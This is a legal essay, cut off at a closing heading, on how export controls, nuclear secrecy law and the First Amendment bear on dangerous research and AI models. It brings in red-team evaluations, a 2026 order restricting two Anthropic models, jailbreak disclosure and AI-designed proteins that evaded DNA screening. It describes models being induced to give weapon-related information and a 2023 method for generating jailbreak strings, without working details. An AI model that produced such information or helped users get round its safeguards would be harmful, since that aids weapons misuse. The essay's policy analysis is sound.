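In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency warned an engineering society that publishing papers on cryptography might violate the arms-export rules, known as the ITAR. The president's science adviser asked the Justice Department for its view. In a memorandum of 11 May 1978, the department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the ITAR were unconstitutional insofar as they imposed a prior restraint on cryptographic ideas developed by private scientists and mathematicians. The office found that the rules lacked clear standards and did not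 guarantee a prompt court decision in which the government had to justify refusing permission to publish. It thought that review before publication might be constitutional if the government corrected those defects.

The memorandum binds no court, but the Ninth Circuit had similar concerns less than three months later in *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978). The company had helped French firms with a technique for making missile parts after the State Department refused it licences. The judges worried that a broad reading of "technical data" would seriously impede scientific research and publishing, so they read the law to require two things:

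- The information had to relate directly to producing a specific item on the list of controlled weapons.
- If it also had peaceful uses, the exporter had to know, or have reason to know, that the recipient intended the prohibited use.

The court held that, with those limits, the licensing system was neither overbroad nor an unconstitutional prior restraint. It reversed the conviction and ordered a new trial.

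In 1981 the Office of Legal Counsel used *Edler* to assess a proposed revision of the ITAR. It saw little constitutional difficulty in applying the rules to a company that contracts to help a foreign arms maker. But it thought they could not constitutionally apply to a speaker who had no connection with any foreign use and merely had reason to believe that a listener might take the information abroad, which is the position of most academics lecturing to foreign students.

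*United States v. Roth* (2011) is the best-known export-control prosecution of an academic. John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force project to control the flight of military drones. He gave Chinese and Iranian graduate students access to project data and took some of it to China, although a university official had warned him that export rules covered the work. A jury convicted him, and he received a four-year sentence.

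On appeal, Roth disputed whether the data were on the weapons list and what the government had to prove about his state of mind. The Sixth Circuit upheld his conviction, holding that the government had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the data were on the list. Because the appeal concerned the regulations and Roth's intent, the court did not decide whether talking to his students about the project was protected speech.

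The Ninth Circuit addressed free speech in *United States v. Chi Mak* (2012), where it upheld the conviction of an engineer who had tried to send naval technology to China. It treated the arms-export law as content-neutral because Congress meant to protect security, not to suppress a message. The precedent is useful to the government, but the prosecution had to show that the documents were not already public, and a defence engineer passing technical documents to a foreign power is an easy case.

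These defendants have little in common with a scientist discussing unpublished results with a foreign postdoc. The exclusions exempt much academic speech before anyone can challenge the rules, and because of the intent requirement, prosecutors pursue people who had good reason to know they were breaking the law. Judges have therefore upheld convictions without deciding how far the government could restrict ordinary scientific conversation. The civilian challenges to encryption controls, *Bernstein* and *Junger*, came closer to settling that question but also ended without a final ruling on the export rules. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit declined to stop the State Department from treating Defense Distributed's online gun files as exports, but the court relied on national security and did not decide the free-speech claim.

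I doubt *Chi Mak* would settle a case about scientific conversation. A deemed-export rule resembles the material-support law in *Humanitarian Law Project* because a violation can depend on what the speaker says. The postdoc's supervisor may discuss a published paper with him, but not a controlled method. A court that accepted this comparison would apply demanding review, though the government could still win, as it did in *Humanitarian Law Project*, if the information would really help someone build a weapon.

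### Biological evaluations

Evaluating a model's biological abilities can produce controlled information even if the testers never touch a pathogen. Bloomfield and colleagues identify three kinds of material that may need a licence when a foreign national sees it:

- **Prompts and test protocols.** An American evaluator might send a British employee of an AI company a protocol that reveals how to weaponise anthrax spores. The ITAR could apply.
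- **Model outputs.** A Canadian tester might get a model to write instructions for making ricin. The EAR could cover the answer, though she might not need a licence because Canada belongs to the Australia Group.
- **Reports.** A European academic at an American university might read an evaluation report that documents dangerous capabilities in detail. Either regime could apply, depending on what the report reveals.

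Whether export controls apply depends more on the details shared than on the topic. A statement that a model answered 80 of 100 virology questions correctly contains almost no information about how to grow a virus, so it would rarely count as controlled information, but an appendix with the model's best answers might.

Many of the people best qualified to run these tests are foreign. Getting a licence can take a month or more, while companies often want to finish an evaluation within weeks. So a company may have to delay a release, test without its foreign experts or risk a violation. Both agencies can issue authorisations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named people. These would help a company with a stable team more than one that needs a specialist at short notice.

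The exclusions help companies less than they help universities. A company that keeps its test results confidential cannot claim that they are published, or that they come from fundamental research it is free to share. The university team in the running example has a better argument because it plans to publish. If it voluntarily left a few dangerous details out of the paper, it might still keep the EAR exclusion, since the exclusion depends on whether researchers are free to publish. If it promised the developer to keep those details secret, it probably could not claim the exclusion for them. The team would then have to consider export law before discussing them with its foreign colleague, even though it had agreed to secrecy for safety reasons.

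#### The rule on assisting weapons work

The EAR also restrict what *US persons*, including citizens and permanent residents, may do even when they export nothing. Without authorisation, they may not provide a service anywhere in the world that they know "may assist or benefit" the design, development or production of biological weapons.

A red-teamer who gets a model to describe how to modify a pathogen for use as a weapon might worry that she has assisted in designing one. Bloomfield and colleagues think this should not count as assistance, because testing a system to prevent misuse differs from developing a weapon. Theirs is the more natural reading, since a test whose results go only to the people fixing the model does not help any weapons programme. But the phrase "may assist" is broad, and a careful lawyer might advise her to wait for written confirmation from BIS.

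In October 2025 OpenAI told the White House that export controls were among the regulatory obstacles to safety testing. It asked for general authorisations that would let AI companies test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without applying for individual licences. Bloomfield and colleagues propose narrower changes. They want both agencies to explain how evaluators can comply, and BIS to confirm that genuine evaluations do not violate the rule on assisting weapons work. They also want exemptions for approved organisations that screen their staff, keep records and accept audits.

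Commerce did not answer these requests in its two major AI export measures of 2026, a June order to Anthropic and a November rule on access to chips. The June order added to the uncertainty by treating access to a whole model as an export, without identifying which of the model's answers contained controlled information.

### When a model's answer is the export

The same rules can apply when a foreigner who is not part of any evaluation asks a chatbot a question. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that current law clearly covers the chatbot's answers, because the definitions of technical data and technology depend on what information can be used for, such as building a missile, and not on whether a person or a model produced it.

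The article describes tests by the Law Reform Institute, where two of Bloomfield's co-authors work. An expert on the ITAR helped assess public models from four leading American developers across several kinds of weapon. The testers used no tricks to get round safeguards, but every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category. The testers did not build anything from the answers, so the experiment does not show that the information was accurate enough to use.

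When an AI model gives export-controlled technical information to a foreign user, the exporter is probably the company that runs the model, because the company decides who gets access and what safeguards to use. The company could still be civilly liable even if the user tricked the model into providing the information.

A developer cannot always defend a model's answers as public information on the ground that the model learned from public websites. Just Security gives two persuasive reasons. The model may combine scattered facts into guidance that no source contains, and an answer sent to one user is not published to everyone. The defense would be stronger for a model that recites a textbook paragraph than for one that corrects a user's unpublished protocol.

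Developers cannot easily make that distinction for every answer. An expert can take hours to classify a piece of information, and the need for a licence depends on the user's nationality, which users can lie about. An absolute duty to prevent controlled answers would therefore push companies to block much ordinary science and engineering. A rule that required reasonable precautions for the most dangerous subjects would burden much less speech and be easier to defend.

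Whether the First Amendment protects such answers depends partly on whose speech they are, which is disputed. If Salib is right that a model's outputs are not the developer's protected speech, the developer has little First Amendment basis for objecting to the rule. Barthold's argument from readers' rights would help an American who cannot get an answer, or a foreign student living in the United States, more than it would help a user abroad.

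### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department applied export controls to a whole model for the first time. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreign nationals everywhere, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

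The letter covered sending the models abroad and releasing them to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the requirement would last until BIS changed or withdrew it. Anthropic could not reliably sort its customers by nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone.

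The order reportedly followed red-team findings about Fable 5's safeguards, whose seriousness Anthropic and the government disputed.

The order was an *is-informed letter*, which BIS uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that BIS has often used such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters let BIS act quickly and privately, without public rulemaking. This one was far broader because it applied to every foreign national, regardless of their country or how they wanted to use the models.

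Commerce eased the order on 26 June, when Lutnick allowed certain organisations to use Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) says his letter covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The requirement for Fable 5 remained. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) reports that he withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

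#### Did Congress authorise the order?

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and the EAR lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach a foreign military-intelligence service. Critics raised four main objections.

The model may not be "technology", which means information needed to make or use some other item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the letter did not identify that item. The government could more easily argue that particular answers are technology. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that an answer may count if someone needs it to develop controlled equipment or software for cyberattacks. That theory would support controlling such answers,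 but the letter restricted the whole model.

**Using a model may not be an export.** A customer sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not by itself reveal it. Foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, a method called *distillation*, and Commerce could argue that this makes using the model an export. But distillation is a weak reason to treat every chat as a deemed export, because the deemed-export rule excludes object code even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

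BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote access. That bill would have been largely unnecessary if Commerce already had the power it claimed in June.

The military-intelligence rule names particular countries, including China and Russia. It may justify keeping a model from their intelligence services, but it is an odd basis for denying it to a Canadian who writes legal software.

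**Commerce may have skipped required steps.** In a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process for identifying an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that is-informed letters do not necessarily go through the interagency review used for licence applications, according to S&P Global (2026). His account describes the agency's usual practice but does not show that it could use an interim control without following the statutory process.

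The second objection is the most serious, because the other powers apply only if there is a release or an export. The order had firmer support where Anthropic's foreign employees could inspect the weights, since that could reveal the underlying technology. It had much less support as applied to ordinary customers.

#### Legion LegalTech v. United States

No judge decided these questions. Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued in Washington on 23 June. CNA reports that the company had built Fable 5 into its product and that its software developers in Canada had lost access. Legion argued that no existing control classification covered access to a cloud-hosted model, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

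MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) describes Legion's claims as statutory. Legion said the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, an emergency-powers statute and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions. It also argued that Fable 5 was "informational material", which the emergency-powers statute protects from certain controls. That protection reflects free-speech values, but Lutnick relied on export law, which has no equivalent clause.

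Legion might have lost even if the order was unlawful, because Congress exempted actions under the Export Control Reform Act from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act. Legion would probably have had to show that Commerce had acted so far outside its powers that a court could intervene anyway. A constitutional claim would not have faced quite the same obstacle, because judges are reluctant to conclude that Congress has barred courts from hearing such claims.

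The company dropped its suit after Commerce withdrew the order, Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether access to a model is an export or whether stopping that access restricts speech.

#### First Amendment objections

A court could find that Congress had authorised the order and still hold that it violated the First Amendment. EFF made three arguments against the order.

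The first argument is that code is speech, as EFF argued when it represented Bernstein. This argument does not fit the order well, because Bernstein wanted to show other people his source code, while Anthropic kept its weights secret and sold access to the running model. Even a court that treated published code as speech might regard selling that access as a service.

EFF also argued that people need access to software tools to communicate. A user who writes and researches with Fable 5 could plausibly make a similar claim, whether or not the model has rights. American users lost access too. The government would answer that their loss was incidental because it never ordered Anthropic to cut them off. But it knew or should have known that an online service cannot easily check every user's nationality. Foreigners abroad would have a weak claim, for the same reason as the foreign affiliates in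 the 2020 HIV-funding case. Foreign employees in the United States would have a stronger one, especially if they could no longer discuss controlled details of a model they had helped to build.

The third argument is about motive. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in response. EFF suspected that the export order was further punishment, because competing models with similar abilities faced no such controls. The government may not use an otherwise lawful power to punish speech. A trial judge found unlawful retaliation in separate litigation over the Pentagon's measures. In September, however, a divided D.C. Circuit panel held that the Pentagon's security concerns justified excluding the company's models, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's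 Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Neither decision shows why Commerce issued the export order in June.

The lack of licensing standards may be a better objection than any of these. The letter required a licence but did not say what Anthropic had to do to get one. If a court accepted that access to the model was closely connected to expression, it could apply the reasoning of *City of Lakewood*, which concerned permits for newspaper racks.

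#### The government's best case

The first argument for the order is that withdrawing a model cannot undo the damage once a foreign intelligence service has used it to find weaknesses in software or copied its abilities. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, considers this the best reason to control a dangerous capability before officials can prove that it is new. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, presents the argument for stopping access first and settling the technical dispute afterwards.

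On speech, the government would argue that it wanted to keep a cyberattack tool from foreign adversaries, regardless of the opinions Anthropic or its customers held. It would cite *TikTok* to argue that courts should defer to that security judgement. The order also left Anthropic free to publish papers about its models and criticise the government. Commerce withdrew the order within three weeks, after the company cooperated on safeguards. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk.

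This is a good case for a short, limited restriction on the models' cyber abilities, but a weaker one for a worldwide ban that also stopped people from using the models to draft contracts or study chemistry. Anthropic maintained that other public models could do what had alarmed officials. If so, the ban may have done little to keep the capability from an adversary. The government could reply that it had no time to separate safe uses from dangerous ones. A court might accept that for a few days, but it should ask for more evidence as the weeks pass.

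#### Remote access since the order

In November 2026 the Commerce Department extended export controls to some remote use of computing power. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to data centres anywhere in the world that provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as an apparent expansion of the authority claimed by Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, because the bureau had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not an export.

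The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it also formally removed a control on the weights of the most advanced models that the Biden administration had adopted in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. The new restrictions apply to chips and servers. Limiting a Chinese company's rental of thousands of processors looks like ordinary regulation of conduct, because the company is using equipment. When a foreign scientist asks a chatbot how to interpret an experiment, the exchange consists of words, and the rule does not determine whether the chatbot's answer is an export.

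## Publishing dangerous findings

Most export controls stop applying once information is public. An official who wants to keep a finding from foreign readers therefore has to stop its author from publishing it at all, and American judges rarely allow that. Even scholars who would leave experiments and model weights unprotected consider a scientific paper speech. The government can still ask an author to withhold material, punish some publications afterwards and, in an extreme case, get an injunction.

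### The Pentagon Papers

In June 1971 the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* printed extracts from a classified history of American decision-making on Vietnam, and the Nixon administration went to court to stop them. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three, four days after hearing argument. The joint opinion is three paragraphs long and holds little more than that the government had not justified a prior restraint. All nine justices also wrote separately, so lawyers look to those opinions for the standard that a prior restraint must meet.

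In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice William Brennan would have required proof that publication "must inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something comparable to endangering a troopship already at sea. His example came from *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), which said that a government could stop the publication of troop transports' sailing dates in wartime. Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the executive that some of the documents should stay secret, but he voted for the newspapers because he could not say that disclosure would surely do direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country.

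Justice Byron White made two points that matter for dangerous science. First, no statute supported the government's request for an injunction, and he left open what would happen if Congress passed one. Second, he warned that the newspapers might still face prosecution, because the government may be able to punish publication under a criminal law, such as the ban on publishing classified information about codes, even when it cannot justify an injunction.

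Later cases limit such prosecutions. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), a radio host broadcast a phone call that someone else had recorded illegally. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected him, because he had obtained the tape lawfully and the call concerned a public issue. The state needs an exceptionally strong reason to punish truthful publication of that kind, though preventing a pandemic might qualify.

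### The hydrogen-bomb article

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, asked the Department of Energy to check the technical accuracy of an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, describing how a hydrogen bomb works. Officials replied that a significant part of it was secret and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

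This time the government had a statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which restricts the communication of *restricted data*. The term covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material that goes into them, and the use of that material to generate energy, unless officials have declassified it. According to FindLaw's *Communication of Restricted Data*, a person who discloses such data with reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the United States, or to give a foreign nation an advantage, can go to prison for ten years. If she intends that result, the maximum is life, according to the official text on GovInfo.

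Lawyers call restricted data "born secret". Ordinarily an official has to decide to classify a document, but information about bomb design falls under the Act as soon as anyone thinks of it. While the case was pending, Goodale (1979), who had been the *New York Times*'s chief lawyer during the Pentagon Papers case, objected in *‘Born Classified’* that the government did not have to show that anyone had classified Morland's information or leaked it.

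In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren granted the injunction. He concluded that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that he could not find in public sources. He accepted that it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial base and a team of experts, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers case because the papers were historical, the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and no statute had covered them.

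Warren's main reason was what he called a "disparity of risk". A later court could correct him if he wrongly silenced the magazine, but wrongly letting it publish could lead to nuclear war, which no court could undo. That argument would justify an injunction against almost any paper on a potential pandemic virus, because a large enough harm outweighs a delay in publishing even when the harm is very unlikely. This is why Brennan had rejected injunctions based on conjecture, and Warren's findings are largely about what the article "could" do.

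Warren also thought people could debate nuclear policy without technical details. Morland replied that secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security, and he could hardly prove that without showing what an outsider had worked out. Warren's point is stronger for a virology paper whose conclusions don't depend on its most dangerous appendix.

No appeals court ever ruled on the injunction. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) consists of a docket entry and the word "dismissed". In September 1979 another Madison paper printed a letter containing similar information, and the Justice Department gave up a day later, as The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported. The appeals court lifted the restraint on 28 September, after more than six months, according to the magazine's account, *The 'secret' revealed*. Morland's article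 appeared in November.

Parker (2009) writes in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that Warren's opinion still provides precedent for decisions about classification. Other judges may find the opinion persuasive but need not follow it, because it is a trial judge's preliminary ruling that a higher court set aside. Courts have not decided whether the government may constitutionally treat a private person's ideas as "born secret."

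The Energy Department's current rules soften the doctrine somewhat. Only the secretary or deputy secretary may decide that privately generated information is restricted data, and the decision must be in writing, according to the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). A companion rule, reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires the department to announce any such decision, but not what the information is.

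### Could restricted data include a model's answers?

Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, argue that the Atomic Energy Act could apply to language models. The Act does not exempt information that someone assembles from public sources, and a model might assemble a bomb design as Morland did. If a company's model gives that design to a user, they think the company may have communicated restricted data. They add that if a model is openly released and anyone can extract the design from its weights, the weights themselves might be restricted data from the moment training encoded the design. A company that keeps its weights private can filter the model's answers, so only the answers would be restricted data.

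The developer's state of mind is the difficult element. Zhang and Henderson suggest that developers' own warnings about nuclear risks could show that they had reason to believe in the danger. They also point out that Warren inferred *The Progressive*'s state of mind largely from how harmful the information was. But the Energy Department had told the magazine that its article contained restricted data before the magazine decided to publish. A developer that warns about future models in general knows much less about any particular answer. Prosecutors would have a better case if officials had shown the developer a dangerous answer and it had left the model unchanged.

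A red-teamer faces a problem similar to Morland's. If a model gives her what looks like a weapon design, she may be unable to tell whether it is correct without asking someone with a security clearance. If she sends it privately to the government, she is unlikely to have reason to believe that anyone will use it against the United States. Posting the full text would be much riskier, but she could still report that the model answers such questions.

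Developers can avoid some of this by working with officials before publication. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* describes a classifier that Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, to separate harmless nuclear conversations from worrying ones. The agency supplied a list of risk indicators. The partners validated the tool on more than 300 artificial prompts, and Anthropic reported 96 per cent accuracy.

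Biology has no equivalent of restricted data. Officials can classify information that the government owns or controls, but they cannot classify a private laboratory's paper just because it would help someone grow a virus. Warren anticipated this gap when he repeated a suggestion from the Federation of American Scientists that genetic engineering might someday reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish. Congress could pass a biological version of the Atomic Energy Act, but it would have to define restricted data much more narrowly, because even an ordinary vaccine study contains data on how viruses infect people.

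### Instructions for committing a crime

Without a secrecy statute, the government has to fit a dangerous publication into one of the general exceptions to free speech. The incitement exception is too narrow. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked about taking revenge on the government, holding that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A paper on how a virus spreads doesn't advocate lawbreaking, and any harm would not be imminent because a reader would need months of work to misuse it.

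Instructions can help a criminal without urging anyone to act. *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) concerned *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that included directions for making a silencer and disposing of evidence. A man who had bought the book followed many of its instructions when he murdered three people in Maryland. The victims' families sued the publisher for aiding and abetting the murders, and the publisher argued that *Brandenburg* protected the book.

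The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the lawsuit proceed. It held that *Brandenburg* protects abstract advocacy but not detailed help with murder. But Paladin had made the extraordinary concession, for the purposes of the case, that it had intended the book to help criminals and had known they would use it to plan murders. The judges indicated that the First Amendment might bar liability if a publisher merely foresaw that some reader would misuse its information. Paladin settled before trial, so no jury decided whether it was liable.

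Congress wrote a similar requirement into a 1999 criminal law, 18 U.S.C. 842(p). It bans teaching people to make or use explosives or weapons of mass destruction, which include biological weapons, and distributing information about how to do so. The maximum sentence is 20 years. A prosecutor has to prove one of two mental states:

- The speaker intended someone to use the information for a federal crime of violence.
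- The speaker gave it to a particular person, knowing that this person intended to use it for such a crime.

A virologist who publishes a method so that colleagues can check it has neither mental state. She may know that a few of her many thousands of readers could be dangerous, but she does not want them to attack anyone and does not know who they are. She would commit a crime, however, if she helped a reader who had told her he was planning an attack.

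Intent therefore usually separates a researcher from an offender. A prosecutor normally has to infer it from what the speaker did. A tester who told the developer first, removed the working steps and wrote for a technical audience has good evidence of a lawful purpose. Posting the same model's uncut answers on an extremist forum under the heading "for our next operation" is evidence of an unlawful one. The Atomic Energy Act is unusual because a person can violate it without wanting any harm.

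Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, doubts that intent should do so much work. In *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), he observes that a page of instructions is equally useful to a criminal whatever its author hoped, and that juries may guess at an unpopular author's motives. He would protect most speech that helps criminals, since most of it also helps honest people. A description of a security flaw, for example, lets burglars break in and lets owners change their locks. He would allow restrictions mainly in three situations:

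- The speaker gives the information to a few people whom she knows are likely to use it for crime.
- The information has almost no lawful use, as with somebody else's password.
- The information could help cause extraordinarily serious harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack.

The last category matters most for dual-use research, because it could apply to a well-meaning scientist who publishes an unusually dangerous method. The category also has no obvious boundary, since much of microbiology could in theory contribute to an attack. A legislature that relied on Volokh's proposal would need to specify how much a publication must add to what an attacker could already find. No Supreme Court decision has adopted the category, though the Court's deference in *Humanitarian Law Project* suggests it might uphold a carefully limited version.

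### H5N1: when a request becomes a restraint

Officials have usually asked, rather than ordered, scientists to withhold dangerous findings. In the H5N1 case, the federal advisory board wanted the journals to print the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The health department passed on the request and promised to arrange access for scientists who needed the missing information.

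Kraemer and Gostin (2012), in *The Limits of Government Regulation of Science*, concluded that the request did not violate the First Amendment because the journals faced no penalty for refusing. Refusal was a real option, as the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* had shown in 2005 when it turned down the same department's request not to publish a mathematical model of a botulinum toxin attack on the milk supply.

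The outcome could have been different if officials had threatened to cut the researchers' funding. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent distributors lists of books it considered unsuitable for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission had no power to ban a book, but the Supreme Court treated its letters as censorship because distributors reasonably felt they had to obey. The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), when the National Rifle Association accused a New York regulator of pressing insurers to stop doing business with it. Officials may try to persuade an editor, but they may not use their power over a grant or licence as a threat.

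The advisory board met again in March 2012 to consider revised versions of the papers. It voted unanimously for full publication of the study led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, and 12–6 for publication of the key data in the study led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam. The authors had clarified their results, including how little the airborne viruses harmed the ferrets. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government granted it an export licence.

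The delay of several months let the board correct its first assessment, which was based on less complete information. A permanent deletion might have been hard to enforce because the researchers had already discussed some of their findings with colleagues. Kraemer and Gostin also pointed out that if officials held the deleted data, members of the public might request it under the Freedom of Information Act, and agencies might have to classify it to keep it secret.

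### The horsepox paper

The government did not try to stop publication of a similarly controversial paper six years later. David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, led a team that rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA made by a commercial supplier. The work took about six months and cost roughly $100,000. The team said it wanted to develop a safer smallpox vaccine, but critics feared the paper would make smallpox easier to recreate. Two journals declined the paper before *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018.

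An injunction against the paper would have had a limited effect because the result was already public. Evans had told a World Health Organization committee about it in 2016, and journalists reported it in 2017. By then, anyone interested in recreating smallpox could learn that the approach worked, which may have been the most valuable information. Officials could argue that the paper's practical details would save an attacker some time. That argument resembles Warren's point about avoiding dead ends, but saving time falls well short of the immediate harm that Brennan and Stewart required.

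As with the lecture on ferret flu, a court applying strict scrutiny would ask why controls on materials were not enough. The government can restrict possession of smallpox and require companies that make DNA to check customers' orders. These controls would also stop someone who learned the technique elsewhere.

### Publishing what a model can do

Publications about dangerous AI models vary in how much useful information they reveal to attackers. An attacker would learn little from a bare score, such as 80 of 100 virology questions answered correctly, except that the model may be worth using. Courts would almost certainly apply strict scrutiny to a law against reporting such a score, and would probably strike it down.

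The state has a better case for restricting the 80 answers if they include a working procedure for making a weapon. Even then, a ban on publishing them would regulate speech, and the state would have to show that the answers added something not already in available textbooks. A researcher can often avoid the dispute by publishing only the score, a description of the grading method and a few harmless examples, but readers then cannot check whether the graders were right.

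#### A weakness in a model's safeguards

A paper may also explain how to *jailbreak* a model, or make it ignore its restrictions. Attackers can use that information until defenders use it to fix the model. In 2023 a team at Carnegie Mellon University and other institutions found a way to generate strings of characters that made several commercial chatbots answer questions they were designed to refuse. The researchers warned the companies before publishing the method and the code.

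A comparable problem arose in *MBTA v. Anderson* (2008), when three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned to tell a hackers' conference about flaws in the fare cards for Boston's public transport. The transport authority obtained a temporary court order against the disclosure, so the students cancelled their talk, although the organisers had already distributed the slides. Ten days later, another judge refused to extend the order. He thought the computer-crime statute probably applied to sending harmful code to a computer, not to giving a talk about one, so he did not have to decide the constitutional question.

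The students had a simpler case than a jailbreak researcher might, because their talk threatened a transport authority's income, while a jailbreak could help someone obtain instructions for growing a virus. But the jailbreak leads to harm only if the model contains dangerous information, the answer is accurate and the user can act on it. Those conditions make an injunction hard to justify under the Pentagon Papers standard. A short delay that gives the developer time to fix the model is easier to defend, especially if the tester agreed to it in return for access. A company that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies, though, so withholding the jailbreak does not fix them.

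### The DNA-screening paper

In October 2025 *Science* published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, a study by Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues that involved both a biological danger and a security flaw. Companies that sell synthetic DNA use software to compare each order with the genes of known toxins and pathogens. The team, led by Microsoft researchers, used AI tools to redesign 72 dangerous proteins, generating more than 70,000 variants with different sequences that might still work the same way. Some screening programs missed many of these variants.

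The team judged the designs by computer and made none of the proteins, so it did not establish how many would be toxic. It shared the problem privately with screening companies and government agencies, and software developers then released improvements. The upgraded tools detected about 97 per cent of the variants that looked most likely to work. The team published after most of the repairs were in place, when the paper was more useful to defenders and less useful to attackers than it would have been earlier.

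*Science* did not publish all the data with the paper. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation in Geneva, controls access to the sensitive files. It sorts the material by how dangerous it is and checks an applicant's identity, affiliation and reasons for wanting it. Approved users agree to conditions that include confidentiality. The organisation can later release material that is no longer sensitive.

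The First Amendment does not restrict this private arrangement, and the authors could have chosen a journal with different rules. It would apply to a federal law that required every author to use the same system, because the government would then be controlling what scientists may publish and whom they may share it with. An applicant who was refused access could argue that the government had stopped a willing author from communicating with her.

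### Biosecurity Data Levels

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose a law of roughly that kind for data that could train biological AI models. They argue that a model's dangerous abilities depend partly on its training data. When developers left viral data out of the training data of two such models, ESM3 and Evo 2, the models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. After researchers trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people, it became better at predicting the sequences of other human viruses and at identifying changes that help the COVID-19 virus evade immunity.

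They sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, or BDLs:

| Level | Data | Main control on access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Almost all biological data | None, though providers may monitor use |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or other eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Verified identity |
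| BDL-3 | What makes viruses likely to infect people more transmissible, harmful or resistant to treatment | Approval of the intended use |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains | Screening before access |

For the two highest levels, scientists would work in a *trusted research environment*, a secure system in which they can analyse data but not download it. Reviewers would check results before releasing them and could withhold a model trained on the most dangerous material. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would cover only newly produced data, apply to privately funded scientists as well as grant recipients, and exempt pathogens causing a serious current outbreak. Lead researchers would classify their data before collecting it, and committees would review those decisions by a fixed deadline.

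#### Would the duty regulate speech?

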